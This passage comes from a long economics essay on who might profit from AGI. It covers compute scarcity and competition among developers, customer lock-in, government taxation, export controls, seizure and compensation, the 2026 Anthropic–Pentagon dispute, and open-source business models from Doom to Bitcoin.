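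A developer has some alternatives to NVIDIA. Demirer and colleagues note that Anthropic, for instance, trains models on chips designed by Amazon, which has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. But this replaces one powerful supplier with another that also owns part of the developer. And chip designers without their own factories still mostly have to rely on TSMC to make their chips.

When computing is scarce, two developers with identical products can both charge far more than their costs. Suppose each sells an AI bookkeeper that costs $2,000 a year to run. If they had unlimited computing, each would undercut the other until the price was close to $2,000. Now suppose they have only enough computing between them for one million clients, and exactly one million firms are willing to pay $20,000 or more. Neither developer has reason to charge less than $20,000, because it can already sell everything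 it can produce.

The developer's contract with its computing supplier determines who gets the other $18,000. If the contract fixes the old price for years, the developer keeps the money until it ends. The supplier can then ask for most of it.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo find it puzzling that NVIDIA and TSMC ration their products when they could raise prices until demand fell to match supply. They suggest the two companies want the market to grow so they can earn more from it later. This is plausible, but it weakens their claim that the profits from scarcity are going to the suppliers. If a chip sells for less than it is worth to the buyer, the buyer gets the difference, so for now some of that money must be going to cloud firms and to developers with favourable contracts.

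SemiAnalysis has argued that scarce computing will let developers keep high margins. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end as companies build more data centres and find ways to run models with less computing. That would reduce chip makers' bargaining power, but it would not necessarily help developers. Each developer's rivals would also have cheap computing, and competition would push them all to pass much of the saving on to users.

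Investors' views of who will profit have shifted a good deal. In *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, Smith (2025) observed that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $1 trillion in August 2025, when NVIDIA alone was worth about $4.5 trillion. He took this as a sign that the market expected competition to limit the developers' profits. By June 2026, PitchBook valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion. Anyone who cited the earlier valuations as evidence that developers' profits would be limited should give some weight to the later one, though valuations aren't a very reliable guide either way.

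### Whether intelligence is what users lack

Garicano and Saa-Requejo also doubt that a slightly better model is worth much to most organisations. They give the example of a tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can compare its files and pick out suspicious returns, but the authority must still justify each adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a cleverer model does little to speed that up.

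They compare this with American hospitals, where the United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on replacing paper records with digital ones. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day on the records and about a quarter with patients. The technology worked, but the hospitals had not reorganised to benefit from it. On this view, the money from AI will go to organisations that change their procedures, redistribute authority and overcome staff resistance.

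The argument needs some adjustment for AGI, which could also redesign the procedures, draft the legal justifications and prepare the appeals. An accounting firm that refused to reorganise might lose its clients to a new firm run by AI from the start. But AGI would still need people's permission, because someone must have the legal authority to impose a tax penalty, and staff or voters may object to letting a machine decide.

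Firms that reorganise successfully might not keep what they gain either. Unless they had protection of their own, such as licences or exclusive data, competition would probably force them to pass much of the money on to their customers, as with accounting firms that have all adopted cheap AI labour.

### If self-improvement makes every system the same

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect a developer to pull ahead of its rivals, but some people argue that it would eventually destroy the developer's profits. In their view, given enough time and computing, all the developers' systems will find about equally good methods. Since the developers also buy similar chips from the same suppliers and train on much the same data, their systems would end up with nearly the same abilities.

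A developer would find it hard to keep an advantage by running its system more cheaply, because AI would also write the software for that and the methods would converge in the same way. The remaining cost differences would come from things like the price of electricity, and the extra profit from finding a cheap source would be due more to the developer's power supply than to its AGI.

If the systems are identical, clients will buy the cheapest. A developer that charges $5,000 for bookkeeping loses its clients to one that charges $4,900, and the undercutting continues until the price falls to the $2,000 it costs to run the system. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two competitors are enough to remove all the profit.

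Narayanan and Kapur think today's market comes unusually close to these conditions, even without self-improvement. At least three developers make similar models at similar cost, they can change prices whenever they like, and software that directs requests to different models makes switching easy. They calculate that AI companies with a net margin of 5% would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion within five years. This probably overstates the revenue needed, because companies deduct depreciation on their data centres before calculating net profit, so they have already recovered part of the investment before the 5% is counted.

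The assumption that developers have equal computing power is the easiest part of the argument to question. A developer with twice as many chips can run more experiments and more copies of its system, even if its methods are no better. If developers had identical software, differences in hardware would matter more, and the profit might go to whichever developer owned the most hardware. The timing of convergence is also uncertain. If it took ten years, a developer could earn a great deal before it was complete.

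Companies might also continue to have different data. A company with hundreds of millions of users knows more about how people talk to a chatbot than one with a few thousand. Supporters of the identical-products argument accept this but say that the company would then be earning money from its data rather than from AGI, much as Bloomberg earns money by selling financial information to hedge funds that compete fiercely. The distinction matters little to an investor if the same company owns both the data and the AGI. It matters more to someone asking whether building AGI is itself profitable, since a company could have the users without being the first to build the system.

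Zero profit is also unlikely to last if developers have to keep spending on new models. At a price of $2,000, the developers in the example recover the cost of running the system but none of the cost of creating it. Investors would notice and some developers would give up, so the rest would face less competition and could charge more. Over time, enough would probably leave for the survivors to earn at least an ordinary return.

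This correction works only if owners care about profit. A government that wanted a national AI system, or a rich company that wanted cheap AI for its other products, might keep competing at a loss for years. A very rich investor who thinks AGI could cure ageing might also reasonably fund a developer that was unlikely ever to pay a dividend.

### Making customers harder to lose

Narayanan and Kapur accept most of the case against selling models but think Garicano and Saa-Requejo are too quick to assume that developers will keep selling only models. Business software companies have had gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave. AI developers are trying to reach the same position by selling finished products and, eventually, "digital workers" that stay with a company and learn how it operates.

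Replacing an AI bookkeeper that had spent three years at a firm would be much harder than switching models. Unless the firm could transfer the system's memory to a competitor's system, it would lose what the bookkeeper had learned about the firm's clients, unwritten rules and staff habits. If the move would cost the firm $10,000, the developer could charge it up to $10,000 more than a rival before the firm had a financial reason to leave. Developers would anticipate this and compete hard for new clients, giving away some of the later profit in advance through discounts or free trials.

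People's attachments can have a similar effect. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, users who liked its manner protested until the company brought it back. A well-known name may be especially valuable in work that customers can't easily judge. People often can't tell how good legal advice is even after receiving it, so they choose a lawyer by reputation. They might also pay extra for an AI lawyer from a developer they trusted, even if a cheaper one was equally good.

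However, Microsoft and Google already have many of these customers. They can add AI to office software that a company already pays for, so it appears to be free. A developer such as Anthropic has to persuade the company to buy something new, often while renting computers from these same competitors. If AI does become hard to replace, the older software firms may benefit as much as the developers.

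*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models how far users could lose out. In the model, a country imports AI from a single foreign supplier that charges each business a fixed fee for access and a further fee for use. The usage fee makes every unit of output more expensive. The access fee means fewer businesses can afford to operate, so consumers have less choice. The supplier typically sets its charges as high as it can without making businesses go back to employing people.

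Workers whom AI has replaced can then be worse off, because their wages have fallen and the goods that AI helps to make haven't become much cheaper. The supplier's profits go abroad, and the country can end up poorer than before it adopted AI. All this assumes that the supplier has no competitors, whereas in the actual market three companies took turns in first place within a year. But if developers made it too expensive for customers to switch, a government would have to regulate both fees, since a supplier that faced a limit on one could recover the money through the other.

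## The case that a government would take control or a share

A developer whose customers couldn't leave would still have to deal with the government. AGI could design weapons, plan military campaigns and break into an enemy's computers, so some people think no government would leave it wholly in private hands. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and thought it absurd to expect the government to let a start-up build superintelligence on its own.

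Governments would have a financial motive too. The US government raises more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. If AI took over much of the paid work, the government would have to replace the lost revenue, and a very profitable developer would be an obvious source.

Few governments could take control of an AGI developer, however. If the company and its computers are in the United States, France can tax its French sales or keep it out of the French market, but it can't seize the model's weights. So the outcome depends mostly on what the developer's home government can do and would be willing to do.

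### Taxes, antitrust and consumer protection

The mildest way to take a share is to tax the profits. The federal rate on American companies is 21%, but during the Second World War Congress taxed profits above a company's normal level at up to 95%. Suppose a developer makes $100 billion a year and Congress sets its normal profit at $10 billion. At 21%, the developer pays $21 billion. If the profit above $10 billion is taxed at 95% and the rest at 21%, it pays almost $88 billion, and the government owes the developer's owners no compensation.

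A profits tax raises nothing from a company without profits, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. If competition had already passed most of the gains on to users, the government would have to tax the users.

Antitrust law can take away a developer's advantage, but the benefit goes to rivals and customers instead of the treasury. In 1956 the telephone monopoly AT&T settled a seven-year antitrust case by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties, including those on the transistor. A leading AI model has usually kept its place for only a few months, so a case that long might end well after the developer had lost its lead.

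The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, has begun with its other job, consumer protection. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in October 2026 the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation opened that summer. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) says the subpoenas run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives.

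The FTC's investigation rests on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which gives it no claim to a developer's weights. But in earlier settlements the FTC has made companies delete algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

Curi thinks the administration's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. There is little evidence so far that the scrutiny is disproportionate. OpenAI also received a subpoena, people at other AI companies have received demands to testify, and the FTC says it will send demands to more organisations.

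### The Pentagon's terms

A government can also use its power as a customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

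Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events using the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new wording, but Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk," and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump had already told all federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models.

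Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave the reasons in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses and could alter the model's weights and guardrails, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, this was the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael doubted that the company could be relied on to keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote kill switch.

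Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and an order from Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as writing that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic."

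The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that motive was irrelevant. The company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and the military can't keep using an old one for ever. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

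Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" with "sabotage," she took it to mean something similarly deceitful, which an openly stated restriction is not. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the designation stands in the meantime. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

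Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it kept its restrictions, its weights and most of its customers, so this was far less than a government takeover. The Pentagon could do without Claude because other companies sell similar models. If only one developer had AGI, giving up that system would probably hurt the armed forces more than the developer. A defence secretary would then have to accept the company's terms or force it to change them, so the mild outcome in 2026 is weak evidence that a government would leave an AGI developer in control.

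### Export controls on models

An export control can stop a product's sales overnight. Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either, including its own foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control to target specific AI models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

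Officials had reportedly found ways to get past Anthropic's safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior administration official who blamed the controls on the company's response to those concerns. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after a review and after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

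*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while foreigners could get comparable abilities elsewhere. The government may also have lifted it because it got the safeguards it wanted. If the commentary is right, a control on AGI would last longer, because foreigners would have no comparable system to buy for a while. The bigger the developer's lead, the more its government could gain by restricting who may use the system, and the more foreign revenue the developer could lose.

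Anthropic cited the order in its prospectus as something that could happen again. The company also said it may suffer "material revenue losses" from the federal ban and the supply-chain label, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic says its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," in a sentence that Axios picked out on 26 October and Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company mentions selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions for its staff. It does not name Trump or his administration, and it expects to keep speaking out.

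Companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. These warnings deserve more weight than most, because much of what they describe had already happened.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. A Chinese developer could therefore keep earning money abroad from a closed model it ran at home. The American order was nearly the reverse, since it cut off users wherever the computers were. The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for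 open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

### Buying in and giving orders

The US government has recently become more willing to own parts of companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, money it had already awarded the company in grants. That month NVIDIA agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. The NVIDIA deal is the more worrying precedent for a developer, because the government used a security rule to get a share of the revenue without buying anything.

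A modest shareholding would bring a government less income than an ordinary tax. If a developer makes a $20 billion profit and pays it all out as dividends, a 10% stake yields $2 billion, while a 21% tax yields $4.2 billion. A stake makes more sense if the government expects the shares to rise in value or wants a say in the company's decisions. A small stake may be enough to give it that say. When a Japanese company bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" with a veto over matters such as moving production abroad.

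The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept contracts for national defence and fill them before its other orders. According to the Associated Press, defence officials in February 2026 raised the possibility of using the act against Anthropic. A developer short of computing power might have to serve the military first and turn other customers away.

It is much less clear that the government could use the act to demand a model without restrictions. Under the rules for these orders, a company may refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are regular terms, or that an unrestricted Claude is a different product that it doesn't make. The government would reply that allowing such a refusal defeats the purpose of the law. In either case, the act doesn't allow the president to take over the company. The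 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency thinks publishing it would endanger national security. Several thousand such orders are in force, and inventors can claim compensation for the resulting damage. A developer can mostly avoid these orders by not applying for a patent, and it has little reason to seek one for a set of weights.

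The government may also use any patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but can't get a court to stop the use, and the same applies when a contractor uses the invention on the government's behalf. Even the threat of such use can lower a price. During the anthrax scare of 2001, American officials considered buying generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer roughly halved its price. But this law, too, is of little use for obtaining weights, because a developer protects them as a trade secret.

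Trade secrets can count as property. In a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to regulators, the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay for disclosing them. But it also held that a company has no claim if it knew the disclosure rules when it submitted the data in exchange for permission to sell its product. Congress might try the same approach by requiring developers to deposit their weights with an agency before selling access. In 2015, though, the Court refused to apply that reasoning to raisins, which it saw as an ordinary product that farmers needed no special favour from the government to sell. Lawyers would have to argue about whether permission to sell access to AGI is a special favour, as it was for pesticides, or whether AGI is an ordinary product.

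A president would almost certainly need a new law to nationalise a developer. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. With Congress's approval, the government can do a great deal. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the state the owner of all the country's fissile material and abolished patents on nuclear weapons, with compensation for the holders.

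### What the owners would be paid

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation." Just compensation normally means fair market value at the time of the taking, which is the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. For a developer of AGI, the date of the taking could be the most important fact in the case.

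Suppose investors give a company a 5% chance of building AGI, and expect it to be worth $4 trillion if it succeeds and $100 billion if it fails. Ignoring interest and risk, the company is worth $295 billion before the outcome is known. If it succeeds and the government then seizes it, paying the owners $295 billion would give them about 7% of what the company is now worth. Paying them the full $4 trillion would cost the government roughly three-quarters of a year's federal revenue.

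The earlier value of $295 billion was a reasonable price only because the shares had a small chance of being worth $4 trillion. If the government paid only that value, investors would lose the gain that justified the price, even though nobody paid more for the shares. An investor who owned 20 such companies, one of which succeeded, would have assets worth $5.9 trillion without a seizure and about $2.2 trillion if the government seized the successful company and paid its earlier value.

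Investors who saw this coming would pay less in the first place, which would lower the compensation as well. Let $p$ be the chance of success, $W$ the company's value if it succeeds, $L$ its value if it fails, and $q$ the chance that the government seizes a successful developer and pays its earlier market price $P$. Then

$$P=p\,[(1-q)W+qP]+(1-p)L,$$

which gives

$$P=\frac{p(1-q)W+(1-p)L}{1-pq}.$$

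| Chance that the government seizes a successful developer | Value before the breakthrough, and compensation |
|---|---|
| None | $295 billion (no seizure) |
| 50% | $200 billion |
| Certain | $100 billion |

If seizure is certain, the company is worth no more than if it failed, and the owners of a $4 trillion system receive $100 billion.

American courts would probably start from the later value, because they value property as of the date it is taken. Congress, however, has based compensation on earlier earnings. When the government ran the railways during the First World War, it paid their owners according to the railways' average income over the three years to June 1917. Under the same formula, an AI developer that had lost money in the three years before a takeover would receive very little.

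The government could also lower the price of a seizure by regulating the company first, since a willing buyer would pay much less for an AGI that nobody may sell abroad. The owners would argue that the restrictions were part of the plan to seize the company, because courts ignore a fall in value that the planned seizure itself caused. If the government only restricts the company and never takes it, it will often owe nothing, because courts rarely treat a rule that lowers a company's value as a taking. A government that wants control without paying $4 trillion therefore has a strong reason to rely on contracts, licences and threats.

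### What governments do for developers

Developers also need governments. Secrecy is worth less if employees can sell secrets without going to prison. In January 2026, for example, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit Chinese companies. Intelligence agencies also know things about foreign hackers that a company could hardly find out itself, and American agencies have begun to act against distillation. Under the Defense Production Act, a company isn't liable for damage that results from obeying an order.

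A government can offer broader protection from lawsuits, as Congress did for nuclear power. In 1954 it began allowing companies to own reactors, but private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, far less than a bad accident might cost. Manufacturers threatened to stay out. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government coverage and excused the industry from damages beyond the combined $560 million.

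Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's part. Each now carries $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, every owner in the country has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. If the damage exceeds that total, Congress has promised to consider further action, but the law doesn't commit it to a particular sum.

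A liability limit like this can be worth a lot to a developer. Suppose its system has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The developer's expected cost is $2 billion a year with full liability, but only $160 million if its liability is limited to $16 billion. The other $1.84 billion a year falls on victims or taxpayers, who would have good grounds to ask for a share of the profits in return.

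Shared insurance would also give AI developers a reason to watch one another, because each would help pay for the others' accidents. But it is easier to decide who should insure a nuclear reactor, which stays in one place and has a known operator. If a stranger downloads an open-weight model, modifies it and uses it to attack a hospital, it isn't obvious who should have bought the insurance.

### The case against seizure

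A government that seized a developer would get the weights and perhaps the computers, but it couldn't make the researchers stay. Most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, and leading AI researchers can earn many times that. A secret project would probably also exclude many foreign researchers, as the June order briefly did at Anthropic. The government could avoid the pay limits by hiring a contractor, as it did in the Manhattan Project, when the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. The researchers would matter less if the system could do AI research itself, which is also when the government would most want to seize the developer.

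The expectation of seizure would weaken incentives long before any seizure happened. In the example above, it cuts the company's value from $295 billion to $100 billion, and it would also reduce the money the company can raise. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome this, but a government that wanted its own country to build AGI first would not. That government would have trouble making a credible promise to leave a successful developer alone.

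The most serious objection is that a state with sole control of AGI would need far less cooperation from its own people. Governments depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse, resign or strike, and AGI could replace many of them. In 2026 Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, took the government to court and won one of its two cases, which a nationalised laboratory could not have done.

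Supporters of government control argue that voters can remove a government but not a company's founders. This is a fair point about a democracy whose elections still work, but it applies less well to a government that could use AGI to keep itself in office. Nick Bostrom has proposed a third arrangement, called open global investment, in which private companies develop AGI and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them.

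## The case that giving software away can pay its maker

A developer that publishes its weights can't charge for copies. Software companies have faced this problem for decades, and a few have made a lot of money from programs that anyone could copy for free.

Copying a program costs almost nothing, so a maker loses little when someone who would never have paid takes a free copy. Suppose a million people want a program and 10,000 of them would pay $40 for it. A maker that charges $40 takes in $400,000. If it also gives free copies to the other 990,000, it gains users who report faults, write add-ons and tell their friends. But the 10,000 who would have paid can then take free copies too, so the maker has to charge for something else that some people want and can't get by copying.

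| Given away | What brings in the money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a program | The rest of the program | Doom |
| The whole program | Support, updates and a trusted name | Red Hat's Linux |
| The program, if users share their own code | Permission to keep that code private | MySQL |
| An operating system for phones | Search advertising and an app store | Android |
| A web browser | The position of default search engine | Firefox |
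| The program, once a crowd has paid | The act of releasing it | Blender |
| The software for a currency | The maker's own holding of the currency | Bitcoin |

### Part free, the rest sold

id Software, a small games studio in Texas, released Doom in December 1993. Anyone could copy the first of its three episodes for nothing, and players who wanted the other two paid about $40. This way of selling software goes by the name of shareware.

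The studio also let other companies sell the free episode. They could charge up to about $9 a disk and keep all the profit, according to id's co-founder John Romero, whom Moss quotes in *Shareware Heroes* (2022), a history of the business. Shops were soon stocking about ten different boxes with the same episode inside. On its earlier games, id had split the profits equally with a publisher, Apogee, but it now kept up to 85% of the price of each full game it sold directly.

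By id's estimate, only 1% of the people who downloaded the free episode bought the rest. At $34 a sale, that averaged 34 cents per free copy. But players and shops paid for the copying, and orders quickly reached $100,000 a day. The game had cost less than $1 million to make, so id could earn that back in about two weeks. The 1% estimate may be too low. By May 1994 id had sold more than 65,000 full games and estimated that there were over a million free copies, which suggests about 6%. Both figures are rough because nobody could count the copies that friends made for one another.

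id even did business with pirates. According to PC Gamer's *John Romero says id Software once sold empty Doom boxes*, it supplied boxes to pirates in Taiwan so that players there could have legitimate copies. "For us, it was distribution," Romero said.

Free distribution did little for Blake Stone, a similar but less exciting shooting game that Apogee released one week before Doom. It got good reviews, and then almost everyone forgot about it. id was also careful about what it gave away. It published Doom's source code, the human-readable text of the program, only in 1997, when it already had a newer game to sell.

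### Free software, paid support

Red Hat, an American company founded in 1993, shared all of its main product, a business version of the free operating system Linux. According to its *Form 10-K* for the year to February 2017, anyone could use, copy, change and pass on the software, provided they didn't call it Red Hat.

Red Hat's customers paid for a subscription that gave them security updates, technical support, compatibility with hardware and software that Red Hat had certified, and some protection against claims that the software infringed someone's rights. A bank could run its payments on a free version of Linux, but it would need its own staff to fix faults at any hour. Customers also agreed to buy a subscription for every machine that ran the software, which prevented a bank from paying for one machine and using the updates on a thousand. Red Hat told investors that its trademarks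 might be its most valuable intellectual property, since its licences let anyone copy the code.

In its last full year before IBM bought it, Red Hat had revenue of $3.4 billion, 88% of it from subscriptions. Its operating profit was $512 million, a margin of 15%, which was less than half of Microsoft's at the time. IBM (2019) paid about $34 billion for the company, ten times its yearly revenue. Red Hat has kept growing since, and IBM (2025) reported that its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 14% higher than a year earlier.

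These figures are weaker evidence about AGI than they look, because Red Hat didn't have to create most of what it sold. It spent $481 million on research and development in the year to February 2017, about a fifth of its revenue, but thousands of programmers elsewhere worked on Linux and the other programs it packaged. In an early economic study of open source software (programs whose source code anyone may read, change and share), Lerner and Tirole argued that concern for their careers explains much of what such programmers do. Other companies paid staff to contribute because they needed the software themselves. A developer of AGI could hope for some help of this kind with its code, but could hardly expect others to contribute tens of billions of dollars of computing.

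In 2023 Red Hat stopped publishing the exact source code of its business version and began providing it mainly to customers. Competitors had used the code to build free or cheaper equivalents, and Red Hat evidently thought it was losing sales to them.

### Two licences for one program

The makers of MySQL, a Swedish database program, earned money by selling exemptions from the conditions on its free copies. In 2000 they released it under the GNU General Public License, or GPL. Anyone could use MySQL for free, but a company that distributed a product containing it had to publish the product's source code on the same terms. A company that wanted to keep its code secret could buy a commercial licence instead, which cost $500 according to Open Life's *Dual licensing (MySQL, Trolltech Qt)*.

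The company, MySQL AB, could sell this second licence only if it owned the rights to the code, so its programmers checked and rewrote whatever outsiders contributed (Välimäki 2003, *Dual Licensing in Open Source Software Industry*). One drawback is that volunteers may feel uneasy about working on a product that someone else sells, according to Producing OSS's *Dual Licensing Schemes*. The owner also has to collect signed forms from them.

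The change to the GPL first cut revenue by 80%, and the company took a year to make up the loss, according to *The history of MySQL AB*, a timeline by the programmer Dries Buytaert. By 2003 MySQL had about 4 million users, and Välimäki estimates that around 0.1% of them paid. Revenue that year was $12 million, or about $3,000 per paying customer and $3 per user. More than half of it came from licences, and a company vice-president told *InfoWorld* (2004) that the share was 65%.

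The computer maker Sun Microsystems agreed to buy MySQL for about $1 billion, according to Gilbane's *Sun announces agreement to acquire MySQL* (2008). Investors had put in only about $40 million. An analyst quoted in Schwartz's *Sun To Acquire MySQL for $1 Billion* (2008) estimated MySQL's 2007 revenue at $75 million.

Yet MySQL earned very little of what customers spent on databases. According to Buytaert's timeline, it had 33% of the world's installations in 2006 and 0.2% of the market's revenue, though its $50 million in a $15 billion market is closer to 0.3%. Users got nearly all the benefit, but the investors still did extremely well.

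Most of those users owed MySQL AB nothing, because the GPL's conditions apply only to someone who distributes the program. A website that ran MySQL on its own computers was not distributing it. Välimäki describes this kind of use as essentially marketing for the paid licence.

### Free products that search advertising pays for

Google lets phone makers use its Android operating system for free, and earns money from advertisements beside search results and a share of what people spend in its app store. Android had generated $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit, according to a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google over Android's use of the programming platform Java (Business Insider, *Android has generated $31 billion for Google, with $22 billion in profit*). The lawyer gave these figures in court on 14 January 2016, and Google objected that they came from confidential documents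 (International Business Times, *Android Netted Google $31 Billion Revenue, $22 Billion Profit, Oracle Lawyer Says*).

Oracle's calculation is not public, and Oracle had a reason to make Android look profitable because it wanted about $9 billion in damages. Google's earnings without Android are also hard to estimate. Many people would have searched on some other phone, but Google would have had to pay the phone's maker. Android Authority reports that Google paid Apple $1 billion for its place on the iPhone, apparently 34% of the revenue from searches there, which would put that revenue at about $2.9 billion.

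Google gave away Android's basic code but kept the app store closed. Phone makers who wanted the store also had to install Google's search. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over this and related conditions, though a court later reduced the fine slightly. Phone makers in China mostly use Android without Google's services, so Google earns little from them.

Google's free Android software took revenue from Oracle, which had been charging phone makers for Java. Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, testified that Android had "a very negative impact" on this income (Fortune, 2016). Some organisations release software in order to weaken a supplier. *What to share, when, and where* (2022), a study of how organisations decide what to release, describes one that wrote its own replacement for an expensive product and then published it. One of its staff said the aim was to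 gain "a competitive advantage in the negotiations" with the supplier. The benefit in such a case is a smaller bill, which does not show up as revenue from the free program.

Mozilla, a non-profit group, gives away the Firefox browser and sells the right to be its default search engine. Its 2023 accounts show revenue of $653 million, about three-quarters of it from such deals, mostly with Google. Users can change the default, but few do. Competition between search engines has helped to keep the price up. In 2014 Mozilla moved the American default to Yahoo, which reportedly agreed to pay $375 million a year.

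Firefox's share of web browsing has fallen from about 30% around 2010 to less than 5%, and Mozilla now depends heavily on payments from Google, which makes a competing browser, Chrome. Mozilla's chief financial officer testified in 2025 that losing them could put Firefox out of business. That September, a judge in the American antitrust case against Google allowed the payments to continue but barred Google from demanding exclusivity.

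### A crowd and a currency

A maker can also charge before the program becomes free. Blender, a program for making 3D images and films, belonged to a Dutch company that had raised €4.5 million from investors and closed in 2002. Blender's creator, Ton Roosendaal, persuaded the investors to release the source code for €100,000. He asked users for the money that July, and they raised it in seven weeks. Blender has been free since October 2002, and donations from companies and individuals pay for much of its development.

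This arrangement avoids the problem that nobody needs to pay for a program once it is free. But each user can still wait for others to pay. The sum was also only about 2% of what the investors had put in, and they accepted it because the company had already failed. A government prize or buyout would work on the same principle, with taxpayers providing the money.

Bitcoin's creator, known as Satoshi Nakamoto, released its software for free in January 2009. The system issues new coins to people whose computers maintain its record of payments, and at first there were few computers besides Nakamoto's. Sergio Demian Lerner, a computer scientist who studied the early record, estimated that Nakamoto collected about 1.1 million coins, or 5% of the 21 million that will ever exist. At $50,000 a coin, they would be worth $55 billion. Nakamoto seems never to have sold them, and selling them all at once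 would greatly lower the price.

Anyone can copy Bitcoin's code, and thousands of people have started similar currencies, most of them now worth little or nothing. A copy of the code doesn't come with people who accept the coins. An AGI developer could likewise try publishing a model that works only for people who pay in the developer's own currency. But a model is useful even if nobody else uses it, so anyone with the weights could remove the payment requirement and run it for free.

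### When cloud firms sell the hosting

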